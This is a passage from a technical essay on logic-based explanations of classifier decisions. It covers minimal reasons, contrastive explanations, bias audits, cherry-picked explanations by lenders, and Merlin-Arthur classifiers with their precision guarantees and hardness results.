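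When the deletion algorithm keeps age in a reason, it normally does so because the verifier found a counterexample. With almost no extra work, an auditor can put the original age back into that counterexample and get two applicants who differ only in age but receive different decisions. If the algorithm kept age only because the verifier ran out of time, the auditor has no counterexample to use, and the presence of age in the reason doesn't prove that age can change the decision.

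Both theorems also depend on which inputs are permitted. If the 30-year-old student's age can vary only from 25 to 35, and her score and balance can change only slightly, her minimal reason shrinks to {purpose} and her approval looks unbiased.

Constraints can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a model uses only the postcode, and everyone in one postcode belongs to one ethnic group that lives nowhere else. If we permit only applicants who fit this pattern, {ethnicity} is a minimal reason, although the model does not use ethnicity. No two permitted applicants differ in ethnicity alone, so the second theorem fails and the model is unbiased by the definition, even though it treats the groups differently.

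### Several protected features at once

A decision can be biased even if no single protected feature was necessary for it. One of Darwiche and Hirth's example classifiers admits students with good grades who also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected. Bob is male, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown, but he did not pass the exam. His admission has two minimal reasons, {grades, sex} and {grades, hometown}. Both contain a protected feature, so the decision is biased. The classifier would still admit him if only his sex or only his hometown were different, but it would reject him if both were.

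An auditor who changes one protected feature at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that Bob's admission was unbiased. But testing one feature at a time on every possible applicant is enough to detect bias in the classifier as a whole. If changing several protected features alters a decision, changing them one after another must flip the decision at some step. Changing Bob's sex first gives a woman whom the classifier still admits, and changing only her hometown then leads to a rejection, so her admission depended on her hometown alone.

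Darwiche and Hirth's case study uses another admissions classifier, whose only protected feature is the hometown. The classifier admits applicants who passed the exam if they are first-time applicants with either good grades or work experience, or if they have applied before and come from a rich hometown. It also admits anyone with good grades, work experience and a rich hometown. Scott, Robin and April all passed the exam and have good grades and work experience. Scott has applied before and comes from a rich hometown. Robin is a first-time applicant from a rich hometown, and April is a first-time applicant who is not from one.

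| Applicant | Minimal reasons | Reasons that contain hometown | Is the decision biased? | Do the reasons show that the classifier is biased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Robin | 5 | 3 | No | Yes |
| April | 2 | 0 | No | No |

An auditor can conclude from any one of Scott's four reasons that the classifier is biased, but not that his own admission was biased. To prove that, she would need all four reasons, or she could change his hometown and run the classifier again.

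In Robin's case, the auditor's conclusion depends on which reason they receive. The reason {exam, first application, grades} shows that the decision is unbiased, while {exam, grades, hometown} shows that the classifier is biased. A feature's presence in one reason is also weak evidence of its importance. First application appears in only two of Robin's five reasons and hometown in three, yet the first reason above includes first application and omits hometown.

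April's case is the hardest for an auditor, who would find no sign of the hometown rule even if she saw both of April's reasons.

### Using the complete reason

The complete reason, which joins all minimal reasons with "or", contains enough information to decide whether a decision is biased. Writing it as a list could take billions of entries, but the same condition often has a shorter form. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, give one for an applicant with the same record as Scott:

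(exam or grades) and (exam or experience) and hometown and (applied before or grades or experience)

They prove that when the complete reason is in this form and has no superfluous parts, each part joined by "and" is a contrastive explanation. Hometown is one of these parts by itself, so changing it is enough to overturn the admission.

To check a decision for bias, an auditor replaces every unprotected condition in its complete reason with "true". Scott's formula then reduces to "hometown", which can be false, so his admission is biased. The complete reason for the loan approval is "(age and purpose) or credit or bank". If age is the only protected feature, this becomes "age or true or true", which is always true, so the approval is unbiased.

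An auditor can test whether a feature is necessary by replacing it with "false" and checking whether the formula can still be true. Scott's admission formula cannot be true without hometown, so hometown is necessary. But the loan formula can still be true through credit or bank when age is replaced, so age is not necessary.

Darwiche and Hirth compute the complete reason without first finding the minimal reasons. They start from a decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that its branches can rejoin. Suppose the diagram for the loan model tests the score, the balance, the age and the purpose, in that order. An applicant can be approved either by having a score above 700 or by having a lower score and qualifying through the remaining tests.

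The method adds a third way, qualifying through the remaining questions whatever the score. It then deletes every option the applicant does not meet, here the one that requires a lower score. This leaves "credit, or qualify through the remaining questions". Repeating these steps at the later questions gives "credit, or bank, or age and purpose". The running time grows in proportion to the size of the diagram, even if the number of minimal reasons grows exponentially.

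With the complete reason, an auditor can also justify some statements that use "because". For example, the auditor can say that the model would have approved the loan even if the applicant had been 18 with a score of 600, because she had 60,000 in the bank. After those changes, {bank} is the only minimal reason left, so the statement meets Darwiche and Hirth's condition for using "because".

Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete for a neural network, but easy for a decision diagram that tests each feature at most once on any path. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a feature is relevant remains NP-hard for these diagrams. Researchers have translated some kinds of neural network into decision diagrams, but a fast method for all of them would imply that P equals NP.

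### Matching the question to the evidence

An auditor can often test her question directly, without computing the complete reason. The table shows what evidence each question needs and how much work it takes to get that evidence for a neural network.

| Question | Evidence | Work for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Were these features enough? | A proof that the set is sufficient | One verifier query |
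| Was this feature indispensable? | The outcomes when only this feature changes | One run for each other value |
| Did the decision depend on protected features? | The outcomes when only protected features change, alone or together | One run for each combination, or one verifier query |
| What could have changed the decision? | A contrastive explanation | About one verifier query per feature |
| Did this feature matter to the decision at all? | A minimal reason that contains it | A search that may need very many verifier queries |
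| Does the model use this feature for anyone? | Two inputs that differ only in this feature and get different decisions | One verifier query on two copies of the network |

Whether a feature was indispensable is the easiest of these questions to answer. A necessary feature is one that can flip the decision by itself, and Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, point out that this makes necessity easy to check even for complex models. The auditor keeps every other feature fixed and runs the model once for each other value of the feature. If the feature is age in whole years, from 18 to 100, that takes 82 runs and no verifier. This method doesn't work for a feature that can take any value in a range, but a verifier can check the whole range with the other features fixed.

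If age is the only protected feature, the same 82 runs are also enough to determine whether the decision is biased. If sex is protected too and has two recorded values, the auditor has 165 combinations of age and sex to check besides the applicant's own. Neither check requires a minimal reason.

A contrastive explanation takes more work. The search starts by letting all features change, then goes through them one at a time and fixes each at its actual value if the decision can still change without it. In their 2026 paper on counterfactuals, Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 decisions by small networks (hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons) trained on 21 tabular datasets. The contrastive explanations averaged 2.1 features, while the minimal reasons averaged 19.7. The median contrastive explanation had only one feature, so at least half of the decisions had a necessary feature.

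Ignatiev and colleagues had to hold a further 20.6 features on average at their actual values to guarantee the new decision rather than just make it possible. Finding the changes and the guarantee together took 0.31 seconds on average. The networks had at most 60 inputs, so this time is little guide to how long the search would take for large image classifiers.

Whether a feature mattered at all is much harder to settle, because the auditor needs to know whether *any* minimal reason contains it. Huang and colleagues' test uses a set that is sufficient with the feature but not without it. Every minimal reason inside such a set must contain the feature, because otherwise the rest of the set would contain a whole minimal reason and be sufficient by itself. Two verifier queries are enough to check a set, but someone has to find it first.

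The search for a reason that contains a given feature uses each failed candidate set to narrow down which sets to try next. Suppose the feature is age and the decision is about a loan. The search might first try {age}, which is not sufficient, so later sets must include another feature. It then tries {age, credit}, which is sufficient, but so is {credit} alone, so later sets must leave out credit. {age, bank} rules out bank in the same way. The search then tries {age, purpose}, which is sufficient only with age, so age is relevant. To prove that a feature is irrelevant, the search must continue until no candidate sets remain.

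*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a survey, describes algorithms of this kind as efficient in practice. Huang and colleagues developed this one for classifiers in which raising an input never lowers the predicted class. Testing a set then takes only two runs of the classifier, one with all the free features at their lowest values and one with them at their highest. An ordinary network needs a verifier query for each test, so the search could be far slower.

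Finding out whether a network uses a feature for anyone is easier than finding out whether the feature is relevant to one given decision. Bassan and colleagues prove this for networks with yes-or-no inputs, assuming that two complexity classes are different, as most researchers think. Two inputs that differ only in age and get different decisions show that the model uses age, and anyone can check them by running the model twice. The evidence that age is relevant to one decision is a sufficient set, and checking it requires a proof about every value of the features outside the set. Deciding relevance, like the smallest-reason problem, is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

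An auditor looking for discrimination can therefore usually avoid the hardest query. She can instead ask whether the model uses age for anyone, and whether changing the applicant's age would change this decision. If the model never uses age, age is irrelevant to every decision.

### When an explanation looks wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that a conflict between a decision's explanation and common sense does not by itself justify reversing the decision. In their simplest case, two nearly identical applicants get different outcomes. If the two should get the same outcome, the model must have made a mistake with one of them, but not necessarily with the one who challenges the decision.

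They make similar arguments about LIME's importance scores and about Anchors explanations, which are sufficient only with high probability. The argument also applies to proven reasons. Suppose an auditor receives {age, purpose} and thinks that nobody should get a loan for those reasons alone. If she is right, the proof guarantees that the model wrongly approves some 30-year-old students with poor credit and no savings. But the original applicant has a score of 750 and 60,000 in the bank, so the model may well have been right to approve her.

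The auditor's intuition may also be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a very high salary, which many people would consider enough for a loan, although large debts or an unstable job history can outweigh it.

They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing the decision. First, other equally defensible models give different results for the person. Second, the lender recorded a value incorrectly, and the correct value would change the outcome. Third, there is relevant information that the model never considered, which no explanation of the model could reveal.

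A minimal reason can help an auditor look for recording errors. In the earlier example, the model refused a 30-year-old a car loan, and the reason was {purpose, credit, bank}. If the lender recorded those three values correctly, a mistake in her age cannot have caused the refusal. If her credit score was really 720 instead of 600, the reason no longer applies, and the model would approve the loan when run again with the correct score. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend letting people see the data held about them and try other values in the model.

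They also argue that European law may already give people a right to all three kinds of evidence. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and express their point of view, but the researchers acknowledge that the regulation barely defines what the right to contest involves.

Their argument concerns decisions that rest on mistaken beliefs about a person, and they deliberately set aside ethical objections. The 18-year-old student might object to the age limit even if the lender's prediction about her was accurate. To show that the refusal depended on her age, she needs only one more run of the model, with her age changed to 30, and does not have to find any explanation implausible.

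## When the audited organisation chooses the reason

An auditor usually gets her explanations from the organisation she is auditing. The lender runs both the model and the program that explains it, and does not want to lose a discrimination case. Because {credit}, {bank} and {age, purpose} are all true reasons for the same approval, the lender can hide bias without lying by showing her the most convenient one.

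### Explanations between adversaries

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes settings where everyone involved wants the most informative explanation they can get from settings where their interests conflict. Developers debugging their own model are in the first setting, as is a company building a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. A bank and a customer it has refused are in the second, because the customer may use the explanation to challenge the decision, and the bank would prefer one that gives no grounds for a challenge.

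They first argue that people want explanations to help them trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and that a false explanation doesn't help with any of these. But they also argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision. The decision has many plausible explanations, and the provider picks one by choosing the method, its settings or the comparison data. On a public credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person, meaning changes to the input that would reverse the decision.

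To check whether an explanation matches the model, an examiner must be able to run the model on inputs she chooses. With that access, she can test the model for discrimination directly, without relying on what the bank tells her.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to minimal reasons. Anyone with the model and a verifier can refute a false reason, so the lender can choose only among valid ones. Running the model on chosen inputs also can't replace a proof, because no practical number of runs covers every value of the remaining features. But I think Bordt and colleagues are right about discrimination, since an auditor can test for it by changing the applicant's age and running the model again.

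The best response is to accept that the provider has a conflict of interest and take the choice of explanation away from it. If the auditor has the model, she can run the explainer herself. If a lender wants to keep its model secret, it could use the approach of *ExpProof* (2025), which applies zero-knowledge proofs to explanations. These cryptographic proofs show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the lender could prove that it had run an agreed method on its model without disclosing the model. This deals with tampering, but the two sides still have to agree on a method, and that method may show only one explanation out of many.

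The law leaves lenders some of this choice. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons. It doesn't set a number, but under its official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and more than one method of selecting them is acceptable. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. As Bordt and colleagues note, the regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in a recital, which is less binding than an article. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people must receive an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation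 of the main elements of decisions based on certain high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules, so a borrower relying on this right would need to check the dates in the current text.

The lender's decision to refuse the 18-year-old a car loan has two minimal reasons, {age, credit, bank} and {purpose, credit, bank}. If the lender cites the loan's purpose, his credit score and his bank balance, it names three accurate factors, within the suggested limit of four, but he doesn't learn that the model has an age rule.

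### Detecting a cherry-picked explanation

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked whether an auditor could detect a provider cherry-picking its explanations. In their opening example, Bob's model has refused Alice a loan. He tells her that she would have been accepted if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. He doesn't mention that she would also have been accepted if she had identified as male. Bob had said that he prefers explanations that change fewer features, so by his own standard he should have given her that one.

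Their definition generalises the example. A provider's specification consists of the models it considers, the methods it uses to generate counterfactuals, and a score that ranks the results, with a rule for breaking ties. An explanation is **cherry-picked** if the specification can produce a higher-ranked one. Whether Bob cherry-picked therefore depends on his ranking. If he had preferred changes that a person can actually make, his answer to Alice might have been top-ranked even though it would have hidden just as much.

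The researchers then simulated a provider that withholds every counterfactual involving a person's sex, relationship or marital status. They used a model that predicts income from census records, and compared what an auditor can detect at each of three levels of access.

With *full procedural access*, the auditor has the code, the model, the random seeds and the ranking, all as the provider states them. Ten runs with different seeds gave ten candidate explanations per person. When the provider claimed to rank them by distance from the original input, the auditor repeated the procedure for ten people and found that some of the provider's explanations were not top-ranked. When the provider claimed to rank them by the number of changed features, many candidates tied, and the auditor found no discrepancies among the first ten people and eight among the first hundred. If 8% is the usual rate,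 an audit of ten random decisions has a 43% chance of missing the selection, and the auditor must check 36 decisions to bring that chance below 5%.

A clean result shows only that the explanations fit the stated procedure. The provider may have tried other procedures first and not disclosed them, which Hinns and colleagues call omittance. Rerunning the stated code cannot rule this out.

With *partial access*, the auditor lacks something, such as the seeds or the model itself, and can only check whether the explanations look worse than they should. The researchers compared the selective provider with an unrestricted one in 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over the same 500 people. In 25 pairs, the selective provider's explanations changed fewer features, so they looked better by the usual standard. The method stops at the first counterfactual it finds, and changing the seed often had a larger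 effect than banning sensitive features.

The auditor can detect almost nothing with *explanations only*, because any explanation could be the top-ranked one if she knows nothing about the model, the method or the ranking. She can sometimes catch a contradiction if she knows the model is simple. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear model with only income and sex as inputs, but its explanations imply that a higher income helps women and harms men. Such a model can't behave like that, so the bank has misdescribed something.

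Hinns and colleagues conclude that rules set in advance will be more effective than detection afterwards. They want providers to publish every setting and seed, regulators to prescribe the seeds where randomness is unavoidable, and industries such as banking to agree on common methods and rankings.

### Checking a minimal reason

The definition also applies to minimal reasons. The candidates are all the minimal reasons for the decision, since some search order leads to each of them, and the ranking could use length or any other stated preference. Quality scores are no better as evidence here, because every candidate is provably sufficient.

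Exact proofs make it easier to refute the lender's claim that its reason is a smallest one. The auditor has to produce just one smaller sufficient set, which a single verifier query can confirm. Proving that no smaller set exists remains as hard as finding a smallest reason.

If the lender says it found its reason by running the deletion algorithm in a particular order, the auditor can check this without repeating the search. A proof that the final reason is sufficient also shows that the algorithm was right to drop every other feature, because all the features in that reason were still fixed at each drop. For each feature in the reason, the lender only has to supply the counterexample that made the algorithm keep it, which the auditor can confirm with one run of the model.

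For the order credit, bank, age, purpose, the correct result is {age, purpose}. If the lender reports {bank} instead, it must show that the algorithm had to keep bank, which would take a refused application with the same age and purpose as the original one. No such application exists, because age and purpose guarantee approval, so the false claim fails. But the lender may still have chosen the order after seeing the result each one gives, so the order needs to be fixed beforehand.

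### Giving the explainer an opponent

All of these checks come after the explanation. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) instead build a classifier that has an adversary from the start. The name Merlin-Arthur comes from a protocol in complexity theory in which a powerful prover, Merlin, tries to convince a limited verifier, Arthur.

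The classifier consists of three programs, Merlin, Morgana and Arthur. Merlin gets the whole input and its true class, and selects a few features that should lead Arthur to that class. Morgana gets the same information and selects features that should lead Arthur to the wrong class. Arthur receives only the selected features, with no indication of which program sent them, and outputs a class or "don't know".

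Morgana's role is to prevent a kind of cheating. Suppose the classes are boats and islands, and every photograph shows both sea and sky. Merlin could send the sea whenever the photograph shows a boat and the sky whenever it shows an island. Arthur would then classify every photograph correctly from Merlin's choice of feature, although neither feature itself contains any information about the class. Morgana can exploit this code by sending the sky from a photograph of a boat. Arthur's best response is to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, and Merlin then has to send something that distinguishes boats from islands.

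Three quantities describe how well this works:

- **Completeness** is the probability that Arthur outputs the right class from Merlin's features.
- **Soundness** is the probability that Morgana fails to make Arthur output the wrong class. "Don't know" counts as a failure for Merlin, but also as a failure for Morgana.
- **Precision** is the probability that an input containing the selected features belongs to the same class as the input they came from. With two equally common classes, features with a precision of 50% are worthless.

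Features with 100% precision resemble a sufficient set, but they guarantee the true class rather than the model's decision, and only for inputs that occur in the data.

Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, illustrates the difference with ships and water. Suppose 95 of 100 photographs with a ship show water, and 40 of 100 photographs without a ship also show water. If Arthur accepts water as evidence of a ship, completeness is 95%, because Merlin can find water in 95 of the ship photographs. But soundness is only 60%, because Morgana can send water from 40 of the photographs without a ship. The precision of water is 95 out of 135, or about 70%. If Arthur accepts only parts of ships, and Merlin finds one in 98 of the ship photographs, completeness is 98% and soundness and precision are both 100%. Real image classifiers have learned to recognise ships by the water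 around them.

One can measure completeness and soundness on test data. Precision is harder to measure, because a piece of a photograph large enough to identify its subject will probably never occur in a second photograph. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound on Merlin's average precision:

precision ≥ 1 − *ε*c − *rε*s / (1 − *ε*c + *rε*s/*B*)

Here *ε*c is the rate at which Merlin fails to convince Arthur and *ε*s is the rate at which Morgana fools Arthur, each taken for the class where it is higher. *B* is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. Finally, *r* is *κ*/*α*, where *α* compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on inputs that contain the features Merlin uses, and *κ* describes a property of the data called **asymmetric feature correlation**.

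The average precision is at least 90% if the classes are equally common, both error rates are 5% and *r* is 1. If Morgana is only a tenth as successful as Merlin, *r* rises to 10 and the guarantee falls to about 60%, which is little better than chance. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers, for instance in hiring, and that auditors would test them with their own Morgana. The guarantee would then depend on how successful the auditor's Morgana is compared with the company's Merlin. For data with 14 features, the auditor's Morgana can try all 3,432 ways to choose seven of them.

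The bound also applies only to the average precision, so it guarantees nothing about any one applicant. If the average is 99%, up to a tenth of the explanations can still have a precision of 90% or less.

### What the experiments found

To test whether the design prevents concealment, Wäldchen and colleagues trained the classifier on census records to accept only men, as a stand-in for a discriminatory hiring rule. They first removed marital status and relationship, which nearly reveal a person's sex. Merlin could send one feature per person and was penalised for sending "sex".

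Without a soundness requirement, Merlin avoided "sex" and sent education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur still told them apart. The researchers then required a soundness of at least 90%, and the classifier could no longer both discriminate and hide it. With the same penalty, Merlin went back to sending "sex", so an auditor would have seen the discrimination. With a penalty about three times as large, Merlin stopped sending it, but accuracy fell to 45%, no better than guessing.

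For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on the same task while penalising them for showing "sex" in their explanations, and repeated this for six common attribution methods. The networks still reached about 98% accuracy, compared with the 75% possible without that feature, yet none of the six methods gave "sex" much weight.

The result was less clear when marital status and relationship stayed in the data. Merlin then mostly sent "relationship", and even under the larger penalty the classifier identified sex with 71% completeness. The bound allows this because a relationship such as "husband" reveals a person's sex. The auditor sees the feature Merlin sends, but she has to recognise it as a substitute for the protected one.

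A second experiment compared the bound with the true precision on handwritten digits, either 2s and 4s or 6s and 9s. These images are simple enough for the same patch of pixels to occur in several of them. One patch that Merlin selected from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all 4s, and one from a 2 appeared in 16 images, all 2s. The measured precision was always above the bound. The two were close when Merlin could send many pixels and far apart when it could send only a few, partly because Arthur then tended to stop identifying one of the classes.

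The tests were small, and each training run took less than 15 minutes. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) adapts the method to harder images by having Merlin and Morgana select concepts instead of pixels.

Merlin can still choose among several good reasons. For the original loan applicant, it could always send {credit}, which would hide the age rule just as a minimal reason can. The Merlin-Arthur classifier needs no verifier, but it has to replace the lender's existing model and cannot explain it.

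### The gap in the guarantee

The bound contains *κ* because features can indicate a class together even if each is uninformative alone. Wäldchen's example has ten images, five in the class and five outside it. In the class, four images show one letter each, A, B, C or D, and the fifth shows four digits. Outside the class, four images show one of those digits each, and the fifth shows all four letters.

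Each letter and digit appears in one image in the class and one outside it. An image that contains an A, for example, is therefore equally likely to be in the class or outside it, so each character has a precision of 50%. If Arthur accepts any letter as evidence for the class, Merlin can convince him for four of the five images in the class, and Morgana can fool him with only one of the five outside it. Completeness and soundness are then both 80%, even though no single letter or digit helps identify the class.

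This works because the letters are spread over four images on one side and concentrated in a single image on the other. Asymmetric feature correlation, *κ*, measures this imbalance and is 4 here. Setting *κ* to 1 would ignore the imbalance and give a false lower bound of 60% on precision. The correct value gives a lower bound of only 30%. More letters and digits make the problem worse. With 99 of each, completeness and soundness are both 99%, but each feature still has a precision of 50%.

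For most real datasets, nobody can calculate *κ*. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it is at most the number of different features an input contains. This limit is manageable if a feature is a rectangle of fixed size, but if a feature can be any set of pixels, the limit grows exponentially and the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful.

### How hard it is to exploit the gap

Wäldchen therefore asked how hard it would be for a dishonest Merlin and Arthur to find such features. The two would try to minimise Merlin's average precision while keeping completeness and soundness above the levels an auditor checks.

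He proves that this is NP-hard by translating a known problem, densest-*k*-subgraph, into it. The task in that problem is to choose *k* points in a network with as many connections among them as possible. For each point, Wäldchen creates an input outside the class. For each connection, he creates two inputs in the class and two features that Merlin could send for them. The honest feature occurs only in those two inputs, so its precision is 100%. The deceptive feature also occurs in the two outside inputs for the connection's endpoints, which lowers its precision to 50%.

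The completeness requirement is so strict that Arthur must accept everything Merlin sends, and the soundness requirement lets Morgana succeed on at most *k* outside inputs. Each deceptive feature exposes the two inputs at its ends. To deceive as often as possible, Merlin must therefore find *k* points with the most connections among them, which is the original problem.

Finding a nearly optimal deception is also hard, according to the second part of the theorem. No fast method can always come within a factor of about *m*^(1/8) of the best deception, where *m* is the number of available features. For a hundred million features that factor is 10, though the theorem describes how the difficulty grows with *m* and guarantees nothing for any particular *m*.

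This second part depends on the Dense-vs-Random conjecture, which holds that no fast method can reliably distinguish a random network from one with a dense cluster hidden in it. The conjecture is unproven but appears to stand. Laekhanukit, Manurangsi and Trabelsi (2026), in *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph*, point out that nobody has shown that approximating the densest-*k*-subgraph problem is NP-hard, even to within a factor of 1.001, so researchers have had to rely on stronger assumptions. The first part of Wäldchen's theorem needs only the assumption that P differs from NP, and neither part uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

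An auditor shouldn't treat either part as proof that deception won't happen. Both show only that every fast method fails on some datasets, and the lender's data may not be among them. Wäldchen notes that training a classifier is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet people routinely succeed at it. The approximation result doesn't rule out deception either, because the best deception can be so much worse than completeness and soundness suggest that even a poor approximation of it would mislead an auditor. He hopes for a proof that deception is hard on typical data, which would first require knowing how features are distributed in real datasets.

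He also expects a practical obstacle, since a code that Merlin and Arthur learn from training data must also work on the test data. That makes an accidental code less likely. It is less reassuring if the lender also collected the data, because the theorem is about how hard it is to find deceptive features, and someone who helped assemble the dataset may already know where they are.

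## Showing all the reasons, or a summary of them

A lender that has to show every minimal reason for a decision can no longer pick the convenient one. The full list also shows which features are necessary, which are relevant, and whether the decision depends on protected features. Producing the list requires finding every reason and confirming that none are left, which contrastive explanations make possible.

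### Reasons as hitting sets

A **hitting set** of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any element would make it miss at least one set. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the minimal reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

A sufficient set must share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, or the decision could still change. Conversely, if a set *S* is not sufficient, some permitted input agrees with the original on *S* but gets a different decision. The features on which the two inputs differ all lie outside *S*, and they include a contrastive explanation, so *S* shares no feature with that explanation. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting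 sets.

Changing a set of features can alter the decision exactly when the remaining features are not sufficient to guarantee it, meaning they contain no minimal reason. The set must therefore include at least one feature from every minimal reason.

For the loan approval, the contrastive explanations {age, credit, bank} and {purpose, credit, bank} have three minimal hitting sets, {credit}, {bank} and {age, purpose}, which are the reasons. Conversely, a set that hits all three reasons must contain credit, bank and either age or purpose, so the minimal such sets are the two contrastive explanations.

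### Listing every reason

An algorithm based on this duality collects both kinds of explanation at once, using each kind to find the other. It adapts MARCO, a method for listing the minimal conflicts among constraints that cannot all hold together. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) uses the version below, called XpEnum, to explain the decisions of simple machines that read text.

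```
reasons = none, contrasts = none
repeat:
    find a minimal set C that hits everything in contrasts
        and contains nothing in reasons
    if there is no such C, stop
    query: is C sufficient?
    if yes, add C to reasons
    if no, shrink the features outside C to a contrastive
        explanation and add it to contrasts
```

Finding *C* does not involve the model, so an ordinary logic solver can do it. If *C* is sufficient, it is already minimal, because removing any feature would make it miss a contrastive explanation on the list. If *C* is not sufficient, changing the features outside it can change the decision. The usual one-by-one search then reduces that outside set to a contrastive explanation, which must be new because *C* hits all the known ones but not this one.

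The table follows the algorithm through the loan approval.

| Round | Candidate | Sufficient? | Added to the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the empty set | No | contrastive explanation {purpose, credit, bank} |
| 2 | {purpose} | No | contrastive explanation {age, credit, bank} |
| 3 | {credit} | Yes | reason {credit} |
| 4 | {bank} | Yes | reason {bank} |
| 5 | {age, purpose} | Yes | reason {age, purpose} |
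| 6 | none left | – | – |

In round 1, all four features are free and the decision can change. It can still change with age fixed, but also fixing any one of purpose, credit or bank would guarantee approval, so those three form the first contrastive explanation. Round 2 could have started from {credit} or {bank} instead of {purpose}, which would have changed the order of the rounds but not the final lists. In round 6, any set that hits both contrastive explanations contains credit, bank, or both age and purpose. Each of these is a known reason, so the algorithm stops.

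The run takes twelve verifier queries, five to test the candidates and seven to shrink the two contrastive explanations. Three well-chosen runs of the deletion algorithm also find the three reasons with twelve queries, but they don't prove that there is no fourth.

### When the list is too long

Every round before the last adds one explanation, and the algorithm cannot stop until it has found all explanations of both kinds. If a contrastive explanation is still missing, the features outside it include at least one from every other contrastive explanation but are not sufficient for the decision, so they contain another candidate to test.

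The list of minimal reasons can be exponentially longer than the list of contrastive explanations, or the reverse. Suppose a model has twenty pairs of features and outputs 1 if at least one feature in every pair is on. All forty features are on. The only way to change the output is to switch off both features of some pair, so there are twenty contrastive explanations. A minimal reason takes one feature from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 minimal reasons.

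In the twenty-pixel green image, changing any eleven pixels can reverse the answer, so the algorithm would have to find 184,756 minimal reasons and 167,960 contrastive explanations. Even at one second per query, testing the candidates would take four days, and shrinking the contrastive explanations would add much more time.

The algorithm can also stop early, and every reason it has found by then is valid. But the order of the search again affects which reasons an overseer sees. Cuartas Granada and colleagues note that choosing the smallest possible candidate each time guarantees that no reason is smaller than the first one found. This makes an incomplete list more predictable but brings back the bias towards short reasons.

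### How far the method has got

Complete lists are most realistic when testing a set of features takes little computation. Cuartas Granada and colleagues explain the decisions of finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time, change state at each symbol, and then accept or reject the string. The features are the positions in the string. Finding one minimal reason takes time that grows only with the size of the automaton and the square of the string's length.

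They tested the algorithm on rules for detecting malicious network traffic, DNA sequences, mazes and artificially generated automata. The traffic automaton had 30,590 states. On average, an input had 50 minimal reasons and 255 contrastive explanations, and the completed runs took 19 to 24 seconds, depending on the variant of the algorithm. These times exclude the hardest cases, since about 1,000 maze runs reached the ten-minute limit.

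For neural networks, *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) considers only inputs within a small distance of the original and proves that the duality still holds.

Their experiments stopped after 100 contrastive explanations per image. Finding them took an average of 253 seconds for traffic signs and 7,133 seconds, or nearly two hours, for handwritten digits. On their largest digit network, finding a single contrastive explanation took about 16 minutes with 30 processors. A partial list like this is enough to refute a proposed reason but not to prove one. Every sufficient set must share a feature with each contrastive explanation, and a set that does so for all 100 may still miss one that wasn't listed.

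In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) build explanations from concepts such as "wheel" or "harbour" instead of pixels. They treat each concept as a direction in the network's internal representation of the image, and they erase a concept by removing its contribution. A set of concepts is sufficient if the decision stays the same whichever of the other concepts they erase. They assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the original decision into a different one. This lets them test a set without a verifier, by erasing all the other concepts at once and running the last part of the network.

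The search took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 images, using fast methods of erasing concepts, vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts and at most 250 rounds per image. For photographs that one network correctly labelled "car", it found an average of 43 minimal reasons and 8 contrastive explanations per image. The researchers then tested every reason found for one car photograph on the others. This raised the average to 548 reasons per image, so the first search had found fewer than a tenth of them. For satellite images of lakes that another network had labelled "pasture", the same step raised the average from 195 to more than 10,000.

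However, some of these reasons may not be sufficient. Canizales and colleagues checked their assumption by restoring random concepts to sets that had passed the test. The decision stayed the same in 53% to 99% of these checks, depending on the network and task. The contrastive explanations don't depend on the assumption, because a set is not minimal if erasing only part of it can change the decision. For a minimal set, it is therefore enough to test erasing the whole set.

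Thousands of reasons are too many to read, so the researchers also looked for a few that recur across images. In most of the groups they studied, a list of ten or fewer reasons included at least one for every image. A developer could use such a list for an overview of a model's mistakes, but it might show her only one of the many reasons for any single image.

### Three summary scores

Another way to shorten the list is to turn it into one score per feature. Biradar and colleagues propose three such scores. They borrow two from the study of voting power, where a minimal winning coalition is a group of parties that has a majority but would lose it if any party left. Minimal reasons have the same structure, with features in place of parties.

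- The **count score** (Holler–Packel index) is the number of minimal reasons that contain the feature.
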